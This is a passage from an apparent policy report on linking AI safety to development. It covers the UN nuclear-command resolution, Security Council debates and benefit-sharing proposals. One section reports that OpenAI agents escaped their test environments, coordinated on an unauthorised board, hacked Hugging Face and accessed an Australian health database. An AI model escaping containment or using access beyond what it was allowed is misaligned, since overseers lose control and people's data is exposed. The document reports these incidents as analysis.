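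But the damage so far is limited. Borea would reject the package only if the rival supplied more than 5 of the 7 units of value. Open models provide far less than that to a country that lacks chips, reliable electricity, trained staff and regulators, and neither WAICO nor Pax Silica has yet supplied these on any scale. Neither offers much help with testing, so a donor who paid for evaluators would have few competitors.

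Donors at Bletchley and Paris also attached no safety duties to their money, before WAICO or Pax Silica existed, so the rivalry did not create the lack of conditions.

Open models pose a more lasting problem because the developer cannot withdraw a model or reliably enforce its safeguards once a government or company has downloaded it. Safety conditions attached to later aid would come too late for that model, so an effective rule has to bind the developer before release. The Chinese and American governments would therefore have to accept such a rule, whatever developing countries agree to in exchange for AI capacity.

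If China and the United States both accepted a common rule, neither would lose partners by applying it. Participants in the July discussion doubted that the UN could achieve much unless the two countries cooperated on specific problems, such as responding to incidents that involve open models. The two governments were then preparing for their first official talks on AI since Donald Trump returned to office.

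## Catastrophic risk in the UN's security bodies

China and the United States agreed on one danger from AI in November 2024, before Donald Trump returned to office, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. A year later Mexico asked the UN General Assembly to demand the same of every nuclear-armed state. The Assembly had limited its 2024 resolutions and the Global Dialogue to non-military AI, so Mexico took its proposal to the First Committee, where all 193 members negotiate on disarmament. The Security Council, the UN body responsible for peace and security, discussed severe risks from AI in September 2025 and again a year later.

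Mexico's text offered developing countries no money, technology or training, so their votes on it show how they treat a severe risk without such incentives.

### AI in nuclear command

Nuclear command, control and communications systems detect attacks, help leaders decide how to respond and carry orders to the forces. *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2026), a paper from RSIS, a research school in Singapore, explains how AI could make these systems less safe. There have been few nuclear crises for a model to learn from, so it might do well in simulations and then mistake something harmless for an attack. An adversary could tamper with its training data. A fast model also leaves leaders less time to think or to talk to the other side, and officers under pressure may trust its advice because it looks more objective than a colleague's.

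The Assembly adopted Mexico's text as resolution 80/23, the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), on 1 December 2025. It has four operative paragraphs:

1. The Assembly "demands" human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI, until states have eliminated nuclear weapons.
2. It urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies under which such systems will never start a decision on nuclear use by themselves, and to inform other governments voluntarily about how they carry these out.
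3. It stresses an urgent need for common understandings and confidence-building measures.
4. It puts the subject on the agenda of its next session, which began in September 2026.

"Demands" is stronger than "calls upon", the verb the Assembly used in March 2024 when it asked states to help developing countries, though neither creates a legal duty. The preamble is also blunter than anything in the 2024 resolutions. The Assembly warns in the sixth preambular paragraph that malfunctions, intrusions and hallucinations (false outputs that look correct) could have "serious and catastrophic outcomes", such as the accidental use of nuclear weapons.

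The resolution partly overlaps with the frontier-risk frame. Both address the risk of people losing control of a decision that could kill millions. But a fairly simple program that misreads radar signals could cause the disaster as easily as a frontier model could. The resolution's demand also applies to the governments that own the weapons, while most proposals on frontier AI would bind developers.

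Mexico introduced the draft with Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta. Ten more countries joined as sponsors, including Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, Indonesia and Ireland. Thirteen of the 16 sponsors are in Latin America, Africa, Asia or the Pacific. Among the sponsors, Costa Rica had just co-led the UN talks on the scientific panel with Spain, and Brazil, Indonesia and Kazakhstan later signed China's agreement on AI cooperation.

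### How states voted

The First Committee approved the draft on 31 October 2025 by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The country-by-country votes published by the United Nations show a clear regional pattern.

| Region | For | Against | Abstained | Did not vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 42 | 1 | 0 | 11 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 27 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Asia and the Pacific islands | 35 | 1 | 9 | 8 |
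| Europe, the Caucasus, Türkiye, the United States, Canada, Israel, Australia and New Zealand | 11 | 5 | 35 | 2 |

No African, Latin American or Caribbean state abstained. Of NATO's 32 members, 29 abstained, and France, Britain and the United States voted against. Austria, Ireland, New Zealand and Switzerland were among the few rich Western states that supported the text.

The plenary vote on 1 December was almost the same, at 118 to 9 with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists the opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Six of the nine have nuclear weapons. The other three nuclear-armed states, China, India and Pakistan, abstained.

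The nuclear-armed governments did not say that a machine should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. In the preamble, the Assembly takes note of the statement by China and the United States and a similar one by France and Britain. According to RSIS, Russia thought it premature for the Assembly to discuss the matter before the nuclear-weapon states had done so among themselves. France, Britain and the United States objected that the text left out the benefits AI might bring to nuclear command, and China's reasons were similar. RSIS suspects that these governments mainly wanted to prevent even a non-binding text from creating expectations about how they handle their weapons. This seems right, since four of the five recognised nuclear powers had already accepted the principle of human control in their own statements.

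The Assembly adopted a broader resolution on military AI the same day by 167 votes to 5. The United States opposed it, though it had supported a similar text in 2024. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, quotes the American complaint that the resolution risked a "global governance regime" with centralised control over the technology. Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi also voted against both resolutions, while France and Britain opposed only the nuclear resolution.

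### The vote on the word "catastrophic"

Four of the nuclear powers (Britain, France, Russia and the United States) had requested votes on the draft or on parts of it, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025). These requests led to a separate vote on the sixth preambular paragraph, which contains the warning of catastrophe. In committee, 94 states voted to keep the paragraph, 8 voted against and 47 abstained. In the plenary, the vote was 104 to 7, again with 47 abstentions.

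Pakistan, a nuclear-armed state, voted for this paragraph in committee and then abstained on the whole resolution. RSIS reports that Pakistan's government thought the text covered too few of the risks, because AI could affect nuclear stability in ways other than through command systems. South Korea, which had hosted an AI summit the year before, voted against the paragraph.

Switzerland, the host of the next AI summit, supported the resolution but abstained on the paragraph. Its delegate said in the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025) that malfunction and intrusion are problems of digital systems in general, and that the wording might overstate the danger by implying that an AI error could directly cause a nuclear incident. The objection has some merit, since people would normally have to take several further steps before a launch. But the paragraph says only that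 such errors "could" lead to disaster, and the Assembly was concerned that AI might weaken those human steps.

Mexico had already softened its draft to win more support. Switzerland cited the text's better balance as a reason for its vote, and Japan, which abstained, praised the revisions. Egypt voted in favour but regretted how much of the original ambition Mexico had given up, and its delegate complained that the nuclear-weapon states had refused to support it anyway. The concessions won over some cautious states but no nuclear-weapon states. Safety advocates who consider weakening a text to bring in the leading AI powers run the same risk of making concessions without getting those powers to sign.

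### What the vote says about the Global South

Of the 115 states that supported the draft in committee, 104 were from Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean or the Pacific. They included Kenya, Nigeria, Senegal and Viet Nam, which also want AI for development. This support is hard to reconcile with some critics' assumption that developing countries generally regard catastrophic risk from AI as a preoccupation of rich countries. Some also spoke about the danger. Mozambique told the committee that "most of today's safeguards predate the age of algorithmic warfare," according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor*.

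Opposition to nuclear weapons, rather than concern about AI, explains much of the support for the AI resolution. Many of the same governments have campaigned against these weapons for decades, and the Assembly's resolution supporting a treaty to ban them received 119 votes on the same day, one more than the AI resolution. But 45 states voted against the ban-treaty resolution and only nine against the AI resolution. Many American allies that oppose a ban did not vote against the demand for human control.

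The larger qualification is that Resolution 80/23 asks nothing of a state without nuclear weapons, so Kenya or Peru had nothing to lose by supporting it. Borea, in the invented bargain with Alda, refuses a safety rule by itself because of the burden it would bear. The vote shows that developing countries will back a rule against catastrophe when others bear the burden, but not whether they would accept a rule that delayed their own access to AI. The vote is still encouraging for safety advocates, because a limit on the largest training runs or on dangerous capabilities would mostly bind companies in two countries, much as the nuclear demand binds nine governments.

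It also suggests where resistance to such a limit would come from. According to Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), rivalry between states, uneven commitments and the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states limit the resolution's effect. That divide persisted a year later. Periódico Zócalo's *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares* (2026) reports that the 75 parties to the nuclear ban treaty ended a December 2026 conference in New York by calling for human control of these weapons because of the risks from AI. The nuclear powers did not attend.

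### The Security Council debate of September 2025

The Security Council has five permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) and ten that the General Assembly elects for two-year terms. Britain first brought AI to the Council in 2023. On 24 September 2025 South Korea, which held the presidency that month, convened an open debate on AI, in which states without a seat could also ask to speak.

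The organisers invited two scientists with different concerns. According to the transcript, the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), Yoshua Bengio warned that a few companies or countries could gain excessive power, that criminals or terrorists could use AI to build weapons or attack networks, and that people could lose control of systems that do not follow their instructions. He asked for international red lines and for technical means of checking that governments keep their agreements. Yejin Choi, a computer scientist at Stanford University, focused on access and asked for smaller models that need less data, shared public computing, tests in many languages and training for researchers in countries that cannot experiment with the largest systems.

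Seven members of the Council came from Africa, Asia or Latin America and the Caribbean, apart from China. The United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General* (2025), a summary of the meeting, reports their main points:

- **Algeria** (Foreign Minister Ahmed Attaf) said that Africa has 18 per cent of the world's people and 1 per cent of its data storage and processing capacity. It did not want to become a "lab rat" for testing AI.
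- **Sierra Leone** (Foreign Minister Musa Timothy Kabba) recalled how slavery and gunpowder had harmed Africans, and asked for a global framework to limit the power of a few countries and companies.
- **Somalia** (President Hassan Sheikh Mohamud) warned of "digital colonialism", particularly in Africa.
- **Guyana** (Foreign Minister Hugh Hilton Todd) shared the concern that advanced economies would gain more from AI and widen the digital divide.
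- **Panama** (Foreign Minister Javier Martínez Acha Vásquez) called urgently for international regulation to secure transparency and equal access.
- **Pakistan** (Defence Minister Khawaja Muhammad Asif) said that AI makes force easier to use and leaves less time for diplomacy, and cited that year's fighting between India and Pakistan.
- **South Korea** (President Lee Jae Myung) compared AI to a tiger cub that could grow into a predator or a companion. According to the United Nations transcript, he also feared that an extreme technological divide could become a "silicon curtain".

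Panama's demand for equal access comes closest to a request for capacity-building. The summary does not record any of the seven asking for money, chips or training, but it gives each speech in the three-hour debate only a sentence or two. António Guterres made the clearest appeal for capacity. It was the last of his four priorities, and he asked governments to support the financing options he had proposed that summer.

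The summary also doesn't record any of the seven warning about biological weapons, and only Lee's image of the tiger hinted at loss of control. Pakistan came closest to describing a concrete catastrophic scenario. The African members were more worried about dependence on a few powerful foreigners, which Bengio had put first on his list of dangers. This concern gives safety advocates and African governments better common ground than most of the summits did, since concentrated power can leave poor countries behind and a single actor's mistake could harm everybody.

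Speakers from outside the Council raised other concerns. Aidarous Al-Zubaidi, the vice-president of Yemen, cited the Houthis' attacks on ships and warned of an uncontrollable escalation if terrorists obtained the technology. Yemen is among the world's poorest countries, and the danger he described, misuse by armed groups, is one of the main subjects of the frontier-risk frame.

Of the permanent members, Britain spoke most directly about catastrophic risk. David Lammy, the deputy prime minister, told the Council that superintelligence was "on the horizon" and warned of new chemical and biological weapons within reach of malicious people (Lammy, in *We must ensure AI strengthens peace and security*, 2025). The American delegate listed "so-called 'existential risks'", social equity and climate catastrophism as ideological fixations that he thought endangered progress, thus rejecting arguments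 from both the catastrophic-risk and development frames. China's vice-minister, Ma Zhaoxu, asked for consensus on global governance and for inclusive AI development.

### The briefing of 23 September 2026

The Council returned to the subject in 2026. In July of that year, AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of their test environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The UN's scientific panel described the episode in a brief as the General Assembly opened in September.

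The brief covers AI agents and the risks of misalignment, in which a system pursues aims its makers did not intend. None of the subjects known to be planned for the panel's first briefs was specifically about frontier risk, so the choice is a sign that it can respond to events. The panel still has no right to inspect a company's systems after a failure. But its members come from every region, and it has now put an incident of this kind before all 193 governments, most of which have no institute that could examine it for them.

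The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes the week that followed. Speakers mentioned AI in 128 of the 194 statements in the Assembly's general debate, up from five statements four years earlier. Guterres had named runaway AI as one of three existential threats, alongside the climate crisis and deepening inequalities. France, which held the Council's presidency, convened a ministerial briefing on frontier AI on 23 September. It was the Council's first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable systems, including loss of human control. The same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics.

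France argued that AI falls within the Security Council's responsibilities if it helps people make weapons or attack other countries, because it then threatens international peace and security. It said that AI makes expert knowledge in the cyber, biological and chemical fields easier to obtain, and that this knowledge can be used for peaceful or harmful ends.

The French government's position on frontier risk had changed considerably in the 19 months since the Paris summit, where it had played the risk down. Ten months before the briefing, it had also voted against the resolution on nuclear command. That vote does not strictly contradict its concern about terrorists using AI, since a government can hold that concern and still refuse advice on its own arsenal. The change on frontier risk followed a year of incidents more than any new bargain with developing countries.

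The Chinese and American governments disagreed about global governance in their replies, as they had in 2025. Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, said that talks between governments about AI must not "drift toward global governance", while China's ambassador argued for more international governance. Kratsios's warning was narrower than the American delegate's speech the year before, because he set a limit on the dialogue but did not treat talk of severe risk as the danger.

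Developing countries on the Council had reasons to be wary of both. Pakistan and the Democratic Republic of Congo were elected members that year. In speeches to the UN that month, Pakistan's foreign minister warned of gatekeeping and the Congolese prime minister backed a capacity-building fund. Neither treated safety and development as alternatives. The Congolese position resembles that of the G77 and China in Geneva, which had asked for concrete support to accompany principles on safe AI.

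### The US–China deal on incidents

The two powers cooperated more outside the Council chamber. The Center on International Cooperation lists their narrow deal on AI incidents among the week's main developments, along with coalitions of like-minded states and the UN's own processes.

The deal is notable mainly for its narrow scope. It concerns incidents, so it can help the two governments when a system has already failed or somebody has misused it. It does not set a common rule on testing or limit the models that their companies may build. But it is the kind of cooperation on a specific problem that participants in the July discussion at Brookings had wanted from the two countries.

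This small deal includes the two governments that matter most, since they hold most of the world's AI computing power. They did not need any developing country's consent or have to settle disputes over chips or finance first.

The same feature is also a weakness, because an incident can begin in a laboratory in California and reach another country's files, as the Australian case shows. Australia, Kenya, India and Brazil are not parties, so their governments would learn of a serious failure only if one of the two powers, the company or the press told them. Safety advocates who want warnings to spread quickly would need a wider system, and poorer countries could then reasonably ask who will pay for the staff needed to receive the warnings and act on them.

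### Whether the Council is the right place

The Security Council leaves out 178 of the UN's 193 members, and no African or Latin American country has a permanent seat. The Stimson Center found it ironic that, in the 2025 debate, an institution whose permanent membership still reflects the world of 1945 was discussing a technology that changes faster than diplomats can agree. States outside the Council can speak in an open debate but cannot vote, and fewer of them usually take part in a briefing. Critics also complained about exclusion at Bletchley, though a summit host can invite more guests next time.

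The case for the Council is that it can adopt decisions that every UN member must carry out, while the Assembly makes recommendations. A decision needs nine of 15 votes, so the Council does not have to wait for 193 governments to agree on a text. In 2004, it used this power in resolution 1540 to require all states to adopt laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other non-state groups.

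However, each permanent member can veto a Council decision, and two of them, the United States and China, host most frontier developers. If the 15 members of the Council in 2025 had voted there on the nuclear command text as they did in the First Committee, Algeria, Guyana, Panama, Sierra Leone and Somalia would have supported it, six members would have abstained, and four permanent members would have vetoed it. The Assembly could put the demand on record only because the states it was aimed at had no veto there.

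So the Council can act mainly on rules that the permanent members want for others. They might agree to require every state to secure powerful models against theft, or to stop private groups from using AI to develop weapons. Such a rule would reduce a real danger, since a thief or terrorist needs only one badly protected country. But governments with few trained regulators would find it hardest to comply, and many of them would see it as the gatekeeping that Pakistan's minister feared, particularly if the leading AI powers accepted no limits on their own laboratories.

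Resolution 1540 partly addresses the first problem. The Council recognised that some states would need help to carry out their new duties and invited states that could help to do so, but it did not set up a fund. An AI version that funded regulators and testers would give poorer countries something in return for a duty they had no vote on, though they would still have no vote.

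## Proposals and projects that join safety to development

Resolution 1540 relied on volunteers to provide the help that poorer states needed. Several researchers have proposed AI agreements that would include such help in their terms. They call it benefit sharing, which *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) defines as efforts to speed up other countries' access to the economic and social benefits of AI. Rich countries could share these benefits out of generosity, but offering them only in return for safety commitments would be issue linkage in the strict sense.

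### The argument for one bargain

The case for such a bargain has three premises:

1. Developing countries suffer harm from AI systems that they have no means of testing.
2. Rules against catastrophic risk need many member countries.
3. Shared benefits can persuade those countries to join.

Poorer countries are exposed to harm. Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan (2025), in *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries*, cite a ransomware attack in 2022 that hit more than 20 government agencies in Costa Rica and cost about 2.4 per cent of the country's annual output. They expect AI to make such attacks more frequent and severe. Their figure for the cost of cybercrime in Africa in 2021, $4.12 billion or 10 per cent of output, must contain a mistake, because $4.12 billion is less than 0.2 per cent of the continent's output. Many poorer countries will not soon have their own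 institutes for testing AI.

Developing countries may not need their own testers, however. Most small countries rely on the medicine regulators of larger ones, and they could rely on foreign AI tests in the same way. A model that can help someone make a pathogen can do so in Nairobi as well as in London, so one competent test would warn both governments. Local testers matter more when the harm depends on language or circumstances. Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave an example in Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South*. The local phrase for "waters have broken" translates literally as "thrown away water", so a health chatbot could miss an emergency in childbirth. A British institute would be unlikely to look for that error. For catastrophic risk, developing countries mainly need prompt access to other people's results and good reason to trust them.

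An AI agreement needs wide membership because people and software cross borders easily. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) compares AI with terrorism and cybersecurity, where a bad actor can move or hide its location. Dennis and colleagues add that states with small AI industries may stay out of an agreement, or evade it, if they expect it to hold those industries back.

But the few states that host frontier developers can do much without the rest, as in the core group that Velasco and colleagues propose or the deal on incidents between China and the United States. For governments, paying early for wide membership is a kind of insurance in case dangerous capabilities spread or developers move to escape the rules.

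A promise of benefits can persuade governments to join only if they believe it. The UN has long asked rich countries to spend 0.7 per cent of national income on aid, but according to Dennis and colleagues only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded that target in 2023. People in more than 150 countries have downloaded Meta's open models, so developing countries may also get many of the benefits without joining, and would then have less reason to accept duties in return.

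The market does not supply everything, though. In early 2025, moderate use of a leading model cost about $18 a month, roughly 9 per cent of average monthly output per person in India and 17 per cent in Ethiopia. Prices have fallen since, but about a third of the world's people lacked reliable internet access. Electricity, internet connections and trained staff are therefore better things to offer than models, but they are expensive, so a promise to provide them is harder to believe.

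### What rich countries and companies could share

Dennis and colleagues describe three kinds of benefit.

| Benefit | Possible forms | Main advantage | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources for building AI | Chips, cloud computing, data, training | Recipients can develop their own systems | The same resources could help train a dangerous model |
| Access to models | Lower prices, online access, open models | Recipients need no AI industry of their own | Some users will misuse the models |
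| Revenue | A share of profits, more foreign aid, a fund that owns AI company shares | Recipients can spend it on anything | Shareholders and taxpayers resist paying |

Sharing revenue carries the least risk of spreading a dangerous capability, but revenue is difficult to obtain. One proposal, the Windfall Clause, would have AI companies commit early to giving away part of any enormous future profits. The promise costs a company little at first, but the company may regret it when the profits arrive. OpenAI once capped its investors' returns but has since abandoned the cap.

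Some proposals state what recipients would do in return. One is modelled on "Atoms for Peace", the American programme of the 1950s that spread civilian nuclear technology. The United States would lead an alliance whose members develop AI safely and keep high-risk models from outsiders. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a stricter plan, in which an international body would certify countries and certified countries would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. The draft in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) only commits governments to work "in good-faith" towards spreading the benefits of safe AI. It names no fund or sum, so it would give a poor country little reason to join.

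Combining access with controls has some support in China too. Zeng and colleagues recommend "controlled" flows of computing power, algorithms and data to developing countries, along with AI development funds at the UN, the World Bank and regional banks. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) joins the two aims more closely by making the non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities one of three pillars, beside redistribution and technology transfer.

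### The danger of sharing, and of conditions

Sharing can increase catastrophic risk by giving more people a model they could misuse. It can also bring more developers to the frontier, where competition may lead them to cut back on testing. Dennis and colleagues accept that the harm from some kinds of sharing could outweigh the benefits.

Dennis and colleagues suggest that a provider of shared computing could monitor what customers run for signs that someone is training a high-risk model. A developer could also keep a model on its own servers and let users reach it online, so that it could refuse dangerous requests and cut off abusers, which it could not do with an open model. For the near future, Dennis and colleagues prefer digital infrastructure and narrow programs for health, farming and public services, which are useful to developing countries and hard to turn into weapons.

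Safeguards such as monitored chips or revocable access make the receiving government dependent on whoever controls them. A frontier state could also restrict a technology that trade would have spread anyway, then offer to relax the restriction as a "benefit". *The LLM Mirage* (2026) goes further and argues that safety controls amount to "enforced technological underdevelopment" for the Global South, because rules based on computing power keep local innovators out. Whether such rules do so depends on where governments set the threshold. A limit at the scale of today's largest training runs would affect almost no developer in Africa, while a low one could affect many.

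### The nuclear bargain

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, is a popular model for AI governance. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites several proposals that draw on the treaty or its inspectors. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, all parties promised to help one another use nuclear technology peacefully, and the five recognised nuclear powers promised to negotiate disarmament in good faith.

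In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine do today. Of those nine, India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. The offer of peaceful technology was not the only reason so few countries built weapons, because American military protection also gave countries such as Japan and West Germany less reason to do so.

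Sharing nuclear technology also spread the capability that the treaty was meant to contain. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Although India was outside the NPT, the exporting countries responded by forming a group to restrict nuclear trade, which many developing countries saw as a breach of the promise to share. Iraq was a party to the treaty but still ran a secret weapons programme, which inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. Until then, they had mostly checked the sites that Iraq declared.

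The five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) have not disarmed. Dennis and colleagues argue that the treaty's restrictions improved security but left an inequality that has become more contentious over time. A government in the Global South could reasonably ask what would make powerful states keep their promises this time under "an NPT for AI".

### The ozone fund

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, including the CFCs then common in refrigerators and spray cans. Developing countries that used little of them received ten extra years to comply. China and India nevertheless stayed out at first, because both expected to need far more refrigeration. In 1990 governments agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay the extra cost of switching to safer chemicals. China joined in 1991 and India in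 1992.

Developing countries have real power over the fund because they hold half of the 14 seats on its executive committee, and a vote passes only with a majority in each half. Governments also acknowledged in the protocol that developing countries' ability to comply would depend on receiving the money and technology. Members stopped trading the restricted chemicals with countries outside the agreement, which made staying out costly.

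Rich countries have put roughly $4 billion into projects through the Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund. Every UN member has joined the protocol, and governments have phased out about 99 per cent of the chemicals it originally targeted. Scientists expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 condition over most of the world by about 2040.

The Montreal Protocol is the better precedent for linkage, because two large developing countries refused its rule at first and accepted it after others agreed to pay. Trade restrictions and the falling price of substitutes also helped. The fund was cheap because it covered only the cost of compliance. In the invented bargain, Borea loses 2 from the safety rule, while the computing fund gives it 7 and costs Alda 3. A fund on the Montreal model would give Borea only 2. If each unit Alda spent gave Borea as much as in the computing fund, this would cost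 Alda less than 1. But Borea would only break even, so Alda might have to add something.

### Where AI differs

Refrigerators work about as well with a safer chemical, but nobody knows how to remove a general-purpose model's dangerous abilities and keep all the useful ones. Narrow programs are the nearest substitute, since a clinic that needs help reading X-rays doesn't need a model that can also write malicious software.

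Cheating is also harder to detect with AI than with CFCs. When factories in eastern China resumed illegal CFC production after 2012, scientists detected the emissions in air samples, and the Chinese government closed the factories. Copying an AI model leaves no such trace. *The Open-Weight Paradox* proposes chips that could certify how much computing a developer used for training and whether the developer completed its safety tests. Dennis and colleagues think such hardware controls still need substantial research.

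Velasco and colleagues attribute part of the protocol's success to its clearly defined scope. Governments could list the chemicals it covered, but they have no agreed definition of "AI safety", so an AI safety fund could spend all its money without reducing catastrophic risk.

The most important difference is who has to hold back. Under the NPT, the countries that received technology were the ones that gave up weapons. An AI agreement would first have to restrain American and Chinese companies, and paying Kenya would not do that. Such payments could buy other things, such as secure data centres, incident reports and a refusal to host developers who are avoiding rules elsewhere. Benefit sharing could therefore bring more countries into an agreement between the frontier states, but could not replace that agreement.

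### The argument that safety serves adoption

Wiaterek and colleagues argue instead that developing countries have their own reasons to want safety. People adopt a technology when they trust it, they say, and investors prefer countries with clear rules. They cite M-Pesa, which spread through Kenya partly because users believed their money was secure. As a warning, they point to the Bataan nuclear plant in the Philippines, which cost more than $2 billion and never operated. They blame such failures on neglect of local risks, and they praise the IAEA for including safety in its help with nuclear technology.

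In a December 2025 press release, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the British government described public trust as vital to AI adoption. In Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026), Sangbu Kim of the World Bank says that developing countries need help to build safety into AI systems before deploying them widely. He also recommends joint exercises with large technology companies, in which officials learn to defend against AI-driven attacks.

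The argument works well for reliability, fraud and cybersecurity, because a farmer who gets bad advice from a chatbot will stop using it, and a ministry hit by ransomware will pay to avoid another attack. It works poorly for the rarest and worst dangers. No farmer will give up a useful chatbot because the model behind it could help a stranger make a pathogen, so adoption gives the company and the government little reason to test for that.

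This argument is also in tension with the case for a bargain. If a safety measure benefits Kenya, nobody needs to pay Kenya to adopt it. Payment makes sense for measures that leave Kenya worse off overall, such as a delay in getting a powerful model. A donor who accepted both arguments would offer training and tools for everyday safety without conditions, and keep the harder bargaining for frontier risk.

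### Kenya in the network of institutes

The closest thing to a working example is the group of AI safety institutes that governments planned at Seoul. KBC's *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco* reports that Kenya joined at the group's first meeting, held in San Francisco in November 2024. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety", and Britain became its coordinator. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya is the only member that is not rich. China and India are not members, though India announced its own institute in January 2025.

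Each member pays for its own institute. Canada has given its institute C$50 million over five years, and Australia A$29.9 million over four. Kenya does not appear to have announced a budget for one. In *AI Governance, Safety and Infrastructure*, Sengupta (2026) calls Kenya's membership "significant symbolic progress" but notes that the gap in capacity remains. Kenya is also missing from the Australian Department of Industry's list of participants at the network's meeting in July 2025.

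The network's best-known joint project tested whether models that seem safe in English are also safe in other languages. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led it, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The testers ran the same exercise on two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in ten languages. Kenyan staff marked the Kiswahili answers and wrote the Kiswahili part of the report, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026). They found that the models often mixed English into their replies and sometimes misunderstood the question.

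*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) reports that the two models' results in Kiswahili differed by as much as 31 percentage points, and that the models sometimes gave part of a harmful instruction after a disclaimer. That is useful to anyone worried about misuse, but the study classes the project as "extractive collaboration". Singapore ran the models on its own platform and built the scoring tools. Kenya did not choose the models or define the measures, and the records do not show that it had a right to repeat the tests, though its staff were credited as co-authors.

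A later exercise tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) includes another Kenyan section on Kiswahili. Its scenarios involve either an openly malicious user or a harmless request that the agent could carry out carelessly. Testing agents is closer to frontier risk than most of what developing countries have worked on in other forums.

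In 2026 the members met again in Seoul and completed their first guidance on good practice. It covers how outside evaluators can choose benchmarks, draw out a model's full abilities and make results comparable. France's institute published advice on testing with few resources, which a small Kenyan team could use immediately.

Information about the most dangerous subjects is harder to share. Canada's institute argues for openness in general, but would withhold sensitive details about biological, chemical and nuclear hazards. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) similarly sorts information into material that the British and American institutes should share freely, a grey area, and "High Trust" material that they probably should not give the network. This caution is sensible because a leak could help an attacker, but it means that Kenya could belong to the network for years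 and learn little about the tests most relevant to catastrophe.

### The network launched in New Delhi

On 20 February 2026, five organisations launched the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI at the New Delhi summit, in a session whose title used the name Global South AI Safety Research Network. The founders are Digital Futures Lab in India, a research centre at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, the Global Center on AI Governance, the Brazilian institute ITS Rio, and the International Innovation Corps. Unlike the AI safety institutes, they do not work for governments. Urvashi Aneja, the founder of Digital Futures Lab, argued that civil society can see harms in daily use that laboratory tests miss.

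She announced five projects for the first year:

- benchmarks for AI in many languages
- a classification of harms related to gender, to support a database of incidents
- guidance for governments that buy AI
- methods of evaluation, beginning with effects on jobs
- an assessment of AI tools for health workers

The founders do not appear to have announced a budget, and the main output so far is a plan. In May, Digital Futures Lab promised a study of how people in the Global South build and use AI, and what risks follow, in *Announcing the Global South AI Safety Report*.

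None of the five projects is about weapons, large cyberattacks or loss of control. Philip Thigo, Kenya's technology envoy, told the launch that safety should include environmental harm, bias and misinformation, so the founders are using "safety" as their partners understand it. These harms are real and richer institutes have neglected them, so the projects deserve funding. But a donor should not count them as reducing catastrophic risk.

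Some of the work could still help with catastrophic risk. A database built for gender-related harm could later record dangerous behaviour by AI agents, and people who learn to test a health chatbot could use those skills on a frontier model. Before the New Delhi summit, the Future of Life Institute (2026) asked for a more direct connection, with countries of the Global South helping to evaluate "extreme-risk AI capabilities" and taking part in international work on biosecurity and loss of control. This would require the richer institutes to clear some Kenyan or Indian testers to see sensitive results, and developers to give those testers access to unreleased models.

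## What safety advocates gained and lost across the cases

No government has yet accepted a safety duty in return for AI capacity, the exchange described in benefit-sharing proposals. Anyone judging the strategy therefore has to look for weaker effects, such as what happened to wording on severe risks when negotiators addressed development alongside it. The table compares the main cases on the four measures.

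| Case | Catastrophic-risk wording | Safety bodies | Governments that joined | Money or duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | "Potential" for catastrophic harm | Scientific report led by Bengio | 28 countries and the EU, with the US and China | Companies accept voluntary testing; £80 million for AI projects, without conditions |
| Seoul, 2024 | Weapons, deception and self-copying | Network of safety institutes | 27 countries and the EU, with the US, without China | 16 companies promise safety frameworks |
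| General Assembly resolutions, 2024 | None | None | Consensus, with both powers as sponsors | Testing "encouraged"; no money |
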